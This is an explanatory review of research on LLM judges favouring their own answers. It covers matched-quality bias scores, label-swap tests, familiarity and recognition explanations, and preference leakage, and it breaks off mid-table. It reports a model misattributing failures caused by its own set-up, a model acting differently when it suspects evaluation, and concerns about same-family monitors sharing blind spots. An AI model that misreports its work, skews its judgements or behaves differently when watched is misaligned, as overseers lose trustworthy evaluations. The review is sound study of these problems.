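In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) control for quality by comparing only answers that are about equally good. They gave twenty models released in 2024 and 2025 the same 100 everyday requests, such as explaining Fermat's Last Theorem or writing a poem for Women's Day. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, served as *benchmark judges* and scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. An answer's quality score is the average of these scores. Two answers to the same request count as equal if their quality scores differ by 0.25 or less.

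One request was for an easy way to clean a showerhead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking both recommended tying a bag of vinegar around it. Claude's answer got 9.5 from Gemini and 9.0 from GPT-5, an average of 9.25. Kimi's got 9.75 and 9.0, an average of 9.375. The gap is 0.125, so the two answers form an equal pair. Scoring everything this way cost $77.81, and Yang and colleagues estimate that human ratings would have cost at least $5,000.

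Each of the twenty models then judged its own answers against equally good answers from the others. The judge saw the two answers labeled A and B, without being told who wrote them, and was asked to reply with a single letter. To guard against position bias, the judge saw every pair in both orders, and it was counted as choosing its own answer only if it picked that answer both times.

Even a fair judge will often pick the same answer in both orders, because small differences can sway it when two answers are close. Yang and colleagues therefore need a baseline from pairs in which neither answer is the judge's own. They take two answers by other models whose scores are within 0.25 of each other and of the judge's own answer, and designate one of them as the target. The baseline is how often the judge picks the target in both orders, and the bias score is

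bias score = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times − share of third-party pairs in which it picks the target both times

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of 1,311 pairs. It picked the target both times in 43.4% of 890 third-party pairs. Its bias score is the difference, 30.7 percentage points, which is the highest of the twenty models.

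The baseline should be about half the share of third-party pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict. Each pair can enter the calculation twice, once with each answer as the target. If the judge picks the same answer in both orders, one of the two entries is a hit, and if its choice changes with the order, neither is. LongCat's baseline of 43.4% therefore implies that it was consistent on about 87% of third-party pairs. If it was equally consistent when its own answer was in the pair, it picked the rival's answer in both orders in only about 13% of cases, compared with 74% for its own.

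### Bias in both directions

Eight of the twenty models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had scores too close to zero to count as biased either way. The table shows results for ten of the models, in percentages and percentage points. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding. The last column comes from a separate test of competence, in which each model judged 100 pairs of other models' answers. The two answers in each pair had quality scores at least 2.5 points apart.

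| Judge | Picks its own answer | Baseline | Bias score | Picks the clearly better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1 | 43.4 | +30.7 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6 | 34.1 | +22.6 | 82 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8 | 41.6 | +15.2 | 81 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 | 50.4 | 41.5 | +9.0 | 86 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3 | 33.7 | +3.5 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5 | 37.1 | +2.4 | 82 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 51 |
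| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.7 | 10.8 | −10.2 | 51 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9 | 27.1 | −15.1 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 42.2 | −22.9 | 84 |

Llama-3.2-3B's results show why the competence test is necessary. Its bias score is almost zero, but it gave the same verdict in both orders on only about 1.4% of third-party pairs. In nearly all the rest, it must have picked the answer in the position it favored. A judge that chooses at random and has weak answers looks fair under this method, although it looked heavily biased under the one in the previous section.

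Yang and colleagues interpret a model's bias score only if the model picks the better answer in at least 80 of the 100 clear pairs. Of the thirteen models that pass, six favour themselves by more than 8 points, four favour others by more than 8 points, and three fall in between. Yang and colleagues call the six that favour themselves "Machiavellian judges", though the experiment recorded only which answers the models picked, not whether they were acting strategically.

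The pass mark is rough. With 100 pairs, a model whose true rate is 80% will often score from 76 to 84. Gemma-3-27B passes with 81 and Gemma-3-12B fails with 78, but that difference could easily be luck. Both have high bias scores, 15.2 and 18.1 points respectively.

Some of the failures look like problems with the test. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are built to reason at length before they answer, but here they had to reply with a single letter and no explanation, and both did little better than chance on the clear pairs. GLM-4.5-Air's result is stranger, because it picked the better answer in only 52% of the clear pairs even though it must have been responding to the answers' content, since its baseline implies consistent verdicts on about 83% of the close pairs.

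### Capability doesn't predict the bias

Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that advanced capabilities are often uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, with low self-preference. Their data support the first half of that claim. Among models whose own answers got high quality scores, DeepSeek-V3-0324 is close to neutral, LongCat and DeepSeek-V3.2 favour their own answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is biased against its own. Accuracy on the clear pairs doesn't predict the bias score either. The correlation across the twenty models is 0.17, and with so few models it would need to be about 0.44 to be distinguishable from chance.

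Comparisons between models from the same developer don't show a consistent trend either. DeepSeek-V3.2's bias score is about 20 points higher than that of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3-0324. The larger Gemma model has a slightly lower score than the smaller one. In the Llama family, the scores move away from zero as size increases, from −0.1 at 3 billion parameters to −6.0 at 8 billion and −15.1 at 70 billion.

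The Llama figures also show a flaw in comparing the size of bias scores across models. A judge can't pick its own answer less than 0% of the time, so its score can't fall below the negative of its baseline. That limit is −8.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and −27.1 for Llama-3.3-70B. Relative to these limits, the smaller model's score is more extreme. It picked its own answer a quarter as often as the baseline (2.0% against 8.0%), while the larger model did so a little under half as often (11.9% against 27.1%).

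Low consistency also limits positive scores, because a judge that rarely gives the same verdict in both orders can rarely pick its own answer twice. Strong models tend to be more consistent, so their scores can be larger in either direction. Researchers therefore have to rule out this effect before claiming that bias grows with capability.

Together with the earlier evidence, these results give little reason to expect that better models will judge their own work more fairly. Chen, Wang and colleagues found less bias in larger models, but much of that difference arose because small models guessed at random. In the matched control by Roytburg and colleagues, a large model, Qwen2.5-72B, kept the most robust preference for its own losing answers. More capable judges are better at noticing large differences in quality, but capability doesn't predict how a judge will choose when the difference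 is small and one of the answers is its own.

### Are the equal pairs really equal?

This method depends entirely on the two benchmark judges. Their scores have a rank correlation of 0.66 (a correlation based on the order of the scores, not their values), so they broadly agree on which answers are better, with many exceptions. Their scores for the same answer differ by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25-point gap that Yang and colleagues treat as no difference. Some of the disagreement may come from one judge being consistently more generous, which would be harmless, but the rest is error in the quality scores.

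The scores are also tightly bunched, so about 66% of all possible pairs count as equal. Llama-3.2-3B's answers counted as equal to a rival's in 53% of cases, even though most of its rivals are many times larger and one would expect it to be by far the weakest writer in the group. The benchmark scores probably miss some real differences in quality. If LongCat's answers were slightly better than their scores indicate, LongCat would be right to pick them more than half the time.

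Yang and colleagues checked whether human experts would classify the same pairs of answers as equal in quality. Three experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of indistinguishable quality, and a pair counted as equal if both answers fell in the same group and unequal otherwise. These classifications matched those from the benchmark scores on 79.8% of pairs. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so agreement on all pairs is probably higher. For close pairs, which are the ones the bias score uses, about one in five classifications still differs from the experts'.

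As another safeguard, the study left the benchmark judges' own families out of the twenty models. But the two Gemma models come from Google, which also makes Gemini. If Gemini-2.5-Pro overrates Gemma's answers, the rival answers matched with them will be better than Gemma's, and a fair Gemma judge would pick its own less often than the baseline. This flaw would therefore make the Gemma models' self-preference look smaller than it is, and both still score above 15 points.

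A harder problem is that the baseline doesn't remove a judge's general preferences. Yang and colleagues argue that a preference for, say, long answers affects both rates equally and cancels out in the subtraction, but it can affect them differently. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, whoever wrote it. Its verdicts on third-party pairs are perfectly consistent, so its baseline is 50%. If its own answers are longer than the rival's in 80% of pairs, it picks its own 80% of the time and gets a bias score of +30, almost the same as LongCat's. The subtraction corrects for inconsistent verdicts, but the score still includes any general preference that happens to match the judge's own style.

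If all twenty models shared a preference for long answers and had no self-preference, any two models judging the same pair of their answers would both pick the longer one. Models that write at length would get positive scores, brief ones would get negative scores, and the average would be close to zero. The actual average of the twenty scores is +1.7 points, with some large positive and negative scores. Genuine biases for and against their own answers could produce the same pattern, so the average doesn't prove that shared tastes are responsible. To find out, the other nineteen models would have to judge LongCat's pairs. If they also picked LongCat's answers about 74% of the time, its high score would reflect a popular style. The main results don't include this comparison.

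By contrast, the small number of requests is less of a problem for the extreme scores. Yang and colleagues recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the 100 requests and got 95% confidence intervals of 25.9 to 35.0 points for LongCat and −27.0 to −18.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An interval that wide does matter for a model like Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507, whose score of 9.0 is only one point above the cut-off for a biased judge. The requests are also nearly all in English, and only three are coding tasks.

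The results by task type are unusable. On writing tasks, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B has a bias score of 0.86 in one table and 0.336 in another. Neither table is consistent with the model's overall score of 0.124, because its scores on the three main task types, which make up 86% of the requests, are all far higher. The overall score for this model is therefore doubtful too.

### Judging one criterion at a time

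Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by changing the prompt so that the judge compares the answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before giving a final verdict. The idea is that a single feature of style, such as a familiar layout, can sway an overall impression but shouldn't decide five separate comparisons.

Yang and colleagues tested the prompt on LongCat, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the two Gemma models, and report that it reduced bias by an average of 31.5%. Most of that comes from LongCat, whose bias score fell by 69.9%, from about 31 points to 9. The reduction for the other three models must average between 10% and 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall average. When they instead asked the same judges to explain their reasoning before deciding, the bias increased slightly in some cases.

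It isn't clear that the judges made the five comparisons. The paper describes the final verdict as a majority vote across the criteria, but the judges were instructed to decide "based on overall quality" and to output only one letter, so the vote can't be checked. They were also told that this approach reduces cognitive bias and makes the comparison more objective, and being told this might have affected their verdicts.

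Yang and colleagues applied the new prompt only to models that favoured themselves. Testing it on models with negative scores, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, would help to interpret the result. If Claude's score rose towards zero, that would suggest the prompt makes judges attend more closely to quality, while a further fall would mean it simply discourages every judge from picking its own answer.

### When one option carries the model's name

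Anthropic, which develops Claude, tests for a different kind of favouritism. Its researchers show a model several options, such as equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, label one as the model's own work, and ask it to pick the best. The label need not be true, whereas in Yang and colleagues' experiment the judge had written one of the answers but wasn't told so. A model could pass one test and fail the other. For instance, it might favour its own style when the answers are unlabelled but avoid any option labelled as its own.

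In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a developer's published account of a new model and its tests), Anthropic reported how much more often a model chose an option when a label tied that option to the model. This measure is well controlled because changing the label doesn't change the option's quality. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of the Claude models compared.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with an automated tool of the same name. An evaluating model invents the scenarios, runs them on the model under test, and scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for self-preference. The result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. The ranking of four Claude models matched the system card's, and Sonnet 4.5 stayed the least biased in nearly every variation of the set-up. The order of the other three, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, shifted considerably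 when the researchers changed how much reasoning the evaluating model did.

Claude Sonnet 4 also favoured itself less when it had more room to reason, with the largest drop between the medium and high settings. This was because it more often pointed out the conflict of interest and declined to judge the option with its name on it, not because it spread its choices more evenly. Declining is sensible when the options are labelled, but it can't prevent self-preference in an ordinary comparison, where the judge doesn't know which answer is its own.

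There are several reasons to treat the Bloom results as provisional:

- Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios and scored the transcripts, including its own. It also knew which model it was testing. Its scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores on a sample of 40 transcripts, but these covered twelve behaviours, so few of them can have concerned self-preference.
- Sonnet 4.5 often remarked during Bloom's tests that it was probably being evaluated. In a version of the self-preference test with two exchanges, its transcripts with more such awareness showed less favouritism. When Gupta and colleagues removed the transcripts with the most obvious flaws, including high awareness, the measured bias rose slightly.
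- To check that Bloom detects what it should, the researchers instructed Claude models to show ten unusual behaviours and compared them with the same models without instructions. Bloom separated the two versions for nine behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, because the ordinary model already promoted itself about as much as the one told to do so.

The two methods gave consistent results for Sonnet 4.5, at least. It was the least biased of the four Claude models in Anthropic's sense, meaning the least inclined to pick an option with its name on it, and without names it picked its own answers far less often than the baseline. This doesn't make it a neutral judge, and a developer who used it to compare Claude's answers with a rival's might get results that were unfair to Claude.

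### Evidence on the newest models

No one has run a controlled comparison of the strongest models of late 2026 on the scale of Yang and colleagues'. Epoch AI, a research group, has tested some of them on tasks from its own daily work, such as designing charts and planning studies, and graded the results by the standard it sets for employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of capabilities, and found that none met that standard.

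Falling short of that standard isn't self-preference, but in an earlier round of the same project, a model did misjudge its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them.

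Anthropic continues to look for related problems in its newest models. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has a section on self-serving bias. The card also reports that in a research exercise with teams of experts, the model overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. This doesn't count as self-preference because the model wasn't comparing those ideas with a rival's.

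Self-preference can be small in recent comparisons between models. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had language models trained to have different characters score the same stories. The judge's character affected the scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or model family. Judges were also no better at recognising an author's character when the author came from their own family.

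## Why do models favour their own output?

Yang and colleagues didn't tell their judges who had written which answer, yet LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own far more often than rivals' answers with similar quality scores. If its answers weren't simply better than their scores indicated, something else about the text must have swayed its verdicts. Researchers have tested four explanations for self-preference:

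- *Self-recognition*: the judge identifies an answer as its own and favours it for that reason.
- *Familiarity*: the judge favours text that it finds predictable, and its own text is usually very predictable to it.
- *Belief about authorship*: the judge favours whatever it takes to be its own work, rightly or wrongly, for instance because a label says so.
- *Shared training*: the judge favours the output of any model trained on similar material, including itself.

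More than one of these explanations can be true. Two models trained on the same material tend to write alike, so each will predict the other's text well. A model might also use predictability as a clue when someone asks which text it wrote.

### Picking out its own summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested self-recognition on 2,000 news articles. Half came from XSUM, where summaries are one sentence long, and half from CNN/DailyMail, where they are three or four short highlights. Each article had one summary by a person and one each by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B. Each model then acted as a judge, comparing its own summary with one of the others. One prompt asked which it had written, and another asked which it preferred. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that the judge assigned to its own summary.

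| Judge | XSUM: wrote it | XSUM: prefers it | CNN: wrote it | CNN: prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.2 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 91.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4 | 51.1 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.5 | 58.2 | 48.1 | 43.1 |
| GPT-3.5, trained to recognise its XSUM summaries | 89.6 | 89.8 | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| GPT-3.5, trained to recognise its CNN summaries | 76.4 | 78.7 | 95.9 | 97.0 |
| GPT-3.5, trained to pick the longer CNN summary | 57.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 18.8 |

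Without extra training, GPT-4 was the best at recognising its own summaries and also favoured them most. Human annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's only 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, so quality is unlikely to explain GPT-4's average preference of 91.2% for its own summaries. However, that average includes comparisons with human-written summaries, where every model's preference for its own output was strongest.

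To test whether recognition causes the preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 500 articles to answer the authorship question correctly. On XSUM, its recognition score rose from 53.5% to 89.6%. Its preference for its own summaries rose from 58.2% to 89.8%, although the training included no questions about which summary was better. Both effects carried over to the other dataset. Llama 2's results were less consistent. The paper gives its accuracy after training as over 90%, but the detailed results show recognition scores from 45.4% to 79.3%.

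The causal claim rests mainly on this parallel rise. As a control, Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. Preference rose and fell with recognition in these models too, and they count this in favour of their explanation. But GPT-3.5, after learning to pick the longer CNN/DailyMail summary, probably went on picking the longer one whatever the question, since every prompt showed an article and two summaries and asked for a "1" or a "2". It gave its own summary a probability of 16.9% when asked which one it had written and 18.8% when asked which one it preferred. A model trained to pick its own summary may likewise have gone on picking it when asked which one it preferred. If so, the training changed the answers to both questions at once, and the experiment can't show why an untrained judge favours itself.

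Results from the untrained models avoid this problem. The more confident GPT-3.5 was of having written a summary, the more it tended to prefer it, with rank correlations of 0.41 on XSUM and 0.37 on CNN/DailyMail. But the preference could instead be causing the confidence, because a model that can't tell which summary it wrote might guess that it wrote the better one. Panickssery and colleagues found that training hadn't improved the models' summaries. An improvement would have made the summaries easier to recognise, but its absence doesn't rule out this kind of guessing.

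They also labelled each summary with its source, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the two sources swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary was 73% with correct labels and 32% with swapped ones, so it mostly followed the label. On CNN/DailyMail the figures were 94% and 89%, so something in the text influenced GPT-4 more than the label did. Swapping the labels made no clear difference to Llama 2.

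Panickssery and colleagues call all this initial evidence. They argue that models that are better at recognising their own output favour it more, but they don't claim to have shown that a judge favours a particular summary because it recognises the summary as its own. The matched control by Roytburg and colleagues also fits poorly with their account, since GPT-4 gave its own losing CNN/DailyMail summaries less support than other models' losing summaries. However, the gold labels in that test are open to doubt.

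### Text that the judge finds predictable

A language model writes in small units called tokens, which are mostly words or parts of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N]

For example, a three-token text with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens at every step. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, because it wrote them by choosing tokens it had given high probabilities.

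Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that self-preference is a side effect of judges favouring predictable text. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same request. Of the eight judges they tested, GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 also chose it 94.5% of the time, but when people preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4 chose that answer only 42.5% of the time. This gap of 52 percentage points probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 comparisons, so many of the 278 exceptions may have been close calls on which even an unbiased judge would often disagree with them.

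Wataoka and colleagues could calculate perplexity for six of the judges, all of them open models from 2023. They grouped the pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. For each group, they compared how often the judge chose a given side with how often the human raters did. Four judges (two sizes of Vicuna, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia-12b) favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. The researchers then separated the pairs that contained the judge's own answer from those that didn't. For these four judges, an answer with a given advantage in predictability got about the same support whether or not the judge had written it.

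This is the most direct evidence for familiarity, but it doesn't cover GPT-4, the judge with the most self-preference, because its developer doesn't release the necessary probabilities. Newer Llama models were added to the analysis and also favoured predictable answers more than people did, but the data contained no human ratings of those models' own answers. Oasst-pythia-12b doesn't fit the explanation either. It favoured predictable answers, and its own were more predictable to it than other models' were, so it should have favoured them, but it slightly underrated them compared with the human ratings.

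Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, estimated how much familiarity might contribute to self-preference. Judges from four model families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, compared answers from all four, but no judge saw answers it had written itself. To control for quality, they compared how much each judge supported the same family's answers. Qwen answers, for instance, got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three. All four families' answers got more support from their own family's judge, by an average of 6.7 percentage points.

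Text from the judges' own family was also much more predictable to them, with a perplexity of about 2, against about 4 for text from other families. An answer's odds of support were about 35% higher when it came from the judge's own family, and about 12% higher after adjusting for predictability. Familiarity therefore overlaps with more than half of the family effect, but the remaining effect is still significant. Awuni and colleagues do not call familiarity the cause, since other features of a family's writing could make it both more predictable to the judge and more likely to win its support. The judges also reversed their verdicts in 55.4% of the pairs when the answers changed places. The researchers counted those pairs as ties, which removes the position bias but probably also hides some real favouritism.

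### When a label says "your own"

It is hard to tell whether a judge favours a text because it wrote it, because the text is good or because the writing is familiar. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by having models select sentences instead of writing them. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a list of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style for a story. In each of 30 runs per model, the model selected the 20 sentences it rated most useful for a single story. The resulting 300 sets contain no trace of any model's wording, but they do reflect different tastes. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

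The same ten models then scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had chosen each set. Seven gave their own sets higher average scores than other models' sets, though much of the difference was deserved. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own sets by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. After adjusting for the quality of the sets and the severity of each judge, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, that gave nearly everything the same scores.

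The data don't support the conclusion that self-preference disappears in blind judging. In an analysis that kept all ten judges and let the size of the bias differ between them, the average was again indistinguishable from zero, but the judges varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the quality being rated. Some judges may well favour their own selections while others mark them down.

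The second experiment tested the effect of labels. For each judge, the researchers matched 40 of its own sets with 40 sets by other models to which it had given nearly the same blind scores. The judge scored each set again, once with a label calling it "your own selection" and once with a label attributing it to "another language model". Half of the labels were therefore false. The average scores were:

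| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Really the judge's own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Really another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label shifted the scores by 0.43 points, and a false label shifted them as much as a true one. The difference between the columns is clearly an effect of the label, since the judge scored the same sets both times. The rows are almost identical partly because the researchers had matched the sets for blind score, so comparing them can't show whether real authorship matters.

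All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "another model" label, but in different ways. Compared with their blind scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised the scores of sets labelled as their own and left the others about the same. GPT-5.5 lowered the scores of sets labelled as another model's by 0.34 points and left those labelled as its own about the same. Six judges did both, raising the first group and lowering the second. Averaged over all ten judges, the "own" label added about 0.15 points and the "another model" label took off about 0.28, so the lower scores under the "another model" label account for roughly two-thirds of the gap.

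In a repeat of the experiment with 90 research proposals, those labelled as the judge's own scored 0.24 points out of 10 higher for novelty and 0.21 higher for excitement, but 0.12 lower for feasibility. This suggests that the label does more than make the judge generous.

Chae and colleagues left model names out of the labels because names carry reputations. They cite an experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them across three judges. Claude then appeared to favour itself and Gemini to underrate itself, although both may only have been responding to the names.

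A model's belief about who wrote a text could affect its judgement whenever the prompt reveals the author, as when a developer asks it to criticise and improve its own draft. In a blind comparison, this belief could explain self-preference only if the model first recognised which answer was its own.

### Models trained on the judge's answers

Developers often train a new model, the student, on answers written by an established model, the teacher. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked whether a teacher favours its own students when judging answers. They took two models that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, and trained three versions of each, each on 30,000 answers from a different teacher: GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Flash or Llama-3.3-70B. The teachers then compared the students' answers to 1,305 requests from two standard benchmarks.

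The *preference leakage score* summarises each pair of teachers and their students:

one student's excess = (win rate from its teacher − average win rate from both judges) / average win rate from both judges

leakage score = average of the two students' excesses

Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's student has an excess of 10/50, or 20%. If there are no ties, Gemini's student has the same excess, and the leakage score is also 20%.

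| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-1.5-Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The last row, where GPT-4o and Llama barely differed in how they rated each other's students, is the best evidence against a general rule that teachers favour their students. The score depends only on the disagreement between two judges, so it can't show which judge is responsible. Gemini's preferences might account for most of the effect in the first two rows. GPT-4o and Llama may also have had similar preferences to begin with.

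The effect depends on how the student learns. Li and colleagues got a score of 23.6% when students imitated the teacher's full answers, but only 5.2% when the teacher chose between answers the student had written. When the prompt included a few of the teacher's answers as examples and the students weren't trained on them, the score was −2.7%. Copying whole answers seems to transmit features that the teacher later rewards. Students trained on another student's answers still had scores of about 20%, so these features survive a second round of copying.

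The teachers mostly failed to identify their students' answers. GPT-4o correctly identified its student's answer in a pair 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%, where guessing would give 50%. A small classifier trained to identify which of the three students wrote an answer was right 82.4% of the time. The answers therefore contain clear traces of the teacher, and a judge can favour its student without being able to identify it, which weakens the case that favouritism requires recognition. Llama's rate is far enough below 50% to suggest that it did detect a difference between the students but attributed the answers to the wrong ones.

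To find out which traces matter, Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite the answers to remove distinctive style, formatting or wording. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the style and to 9.8% without the formatting. Removing distinctive wording lowered it to 11.2%, also a large drop, although they conclude that wording matters little. All three kinds of rewriting may have lowered the score partly by adding Qwen's own style to every answer.

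Belonging to the same family as the teacher has a weaker effect than being the teacher. When GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini-1.5-Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash, the score was 8.9%, and with the older GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-1.0-Pro it was 2.8%.

Garg's experiment with trained characters tested a broader form of shared training. He was concerned that the best monitor for an AI system may be a model built on the same base, which could share the system's dispositions and blind spots. But judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or family. Together with the small leakage scores between distantly related models, this suggests that a common origin matters less than having learned to write in the same way. Familiarity could explain that pattern, since a judge should find text predictable if the writer learned from the judge's answers.

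### Making the same mistake twice

A model that repeats its original mistake while judging, as in the maths example used to explain the matched control, can favour its own errors without recognising its own text or preferring familiar text. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* made the similar point that two attempts at a question by the same model are more likely to agree than attempts by two different models, just as a person who marks their own answer a week later is more likely to agree with it than someone else would be.

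Suppose a judge solves each maths problem afresh and approves any answer that matches its new result. On problems it originally got wrong, the new result matches its own earlier answer 60% of the time and another model's wrong answer 15% of the time. The judge therefore approves its own wrong answers 45 percentage points more often, which looks like self-preference. But the gap would be the same if the judge couldn't tell which answers were its own.

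This can also make a judge favour other models that make the same mistakes. According to The Decoder, researchers who developed CAPA, a measure of how similar two models' errors are, found that judges tend to favour models with errors like their own. But repeated mistakes can't be the whole explanation. When Roytburg and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-72B's wrong answers only with wrong answers that gave the same final result, some of the model's extra support for its own answers remained.

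Something similar could happen when there is no right answer. A model that centres its summary on the cost of a new bridge may look for the cost when it judges other summaries. The blind experiment by Chae and colleagues gives little support for this. Their models chose similar story ingredients from one run to the next, but the eight judges that clearly distinguished between sets of ingredients showed almost no average preference for their own, after adjustment for the quality of the sets and the severity of the judges.

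### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different result in a suitable experiment:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Self-preference disappears for answers that the judge can't identify as its own, even if they are very predictable to it |
| Familiarity | The judge gives equal support to equally good and equally predictable answers, whoever wrote them |
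| Belief about authorship | The preference moves to the other answer when someone swaps the labels |
| Shared training | The judge favours answers by other models trained on the same material about as much as its own |
| Repeated mistakes | Self-preference disappears when the judge's wrong answer and the substitute give the same final result |

Paraphrasing a judge's answers is a poor way to test whether it favours them because it recognises them or because it finds them predictable, since paraphrasing makes them both harder to recognise and less predictable. A better test would be to train the judge on a rival's answers, without mentioning who wrote them, until it finds them as predictable as its own. The judge should then start to favour the rival's answers if familiarity is the cause, but keep favouring its own if the cause is recognition, for as long as it can tell the two apart.

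Researchers can also sort existing answers by predictability and by whether the judge recognises them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) did this and found that, on coding tasks, self-preference persisted among the most predictable outputs and differed clearly between outputs the judge recognised and those it didn't. That result favours recognition over familiarity, at least for code. In blind comparisons of everyday answers, the evidence for familiarity is stronger, because Awuni and colleagues measured it directly, while the main experiment on recognition may have trained its models to give the same answer to two different questions.

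Neither explanation easily accounts for judges biased against their own output, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Yang and colleagues' experiment. A judge that favours predictable text should favour its own. Recognition could produce a negative bias if training had taught a model not to promote itself. In that case, Claude should mark down only the answers it recognises as its own.

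## How does a judge's reliability vary with the subject?

A judge model's accuracy, its self-preference, and the level of agreement among the human experts it is compared with can all vary by subject. A single figure for how often the judge agrees with the experts combines all three. If a judge gives the same grade as a lawyer on 70% of essays, it may be doing as well as anyone could, because two lawyers might also agree on only 70%. The same figure would be poor for arithmetic problems with one right answer. In both cases, you can't tell from the figure whether the judge favors its own work.

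### The same judges on instructions, code and medical advice

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins had twelve models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families answer the same requests. Each model then checked all the answers, including its own, against rubrics. The requests came from three benchmarks:

- *IFEval* has 541 requests with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas".
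- *LiveCodeBench* supplied 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests. The judge reads a program and decides whether it would pass a given test.
- *HealthBench* has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria, which range from factual accuracy to tone. Some criteria describe faults, and an answer loses points for meeting them.

For each judge and each author, the *overestimation rate* is the share of failed criteria that the judge wrongly marks in the author's favour. The researchers then calculate

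self-preference ratio = overestimation rate for the judge's own answers / average overestimation rate for models from other families

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table gives the ratios for six of the judges, with 95% confidence intervals. If an interval includes 1, the data can't distinguish the judge from an unbiased one.

| Judge | Instructions | Code | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
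| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
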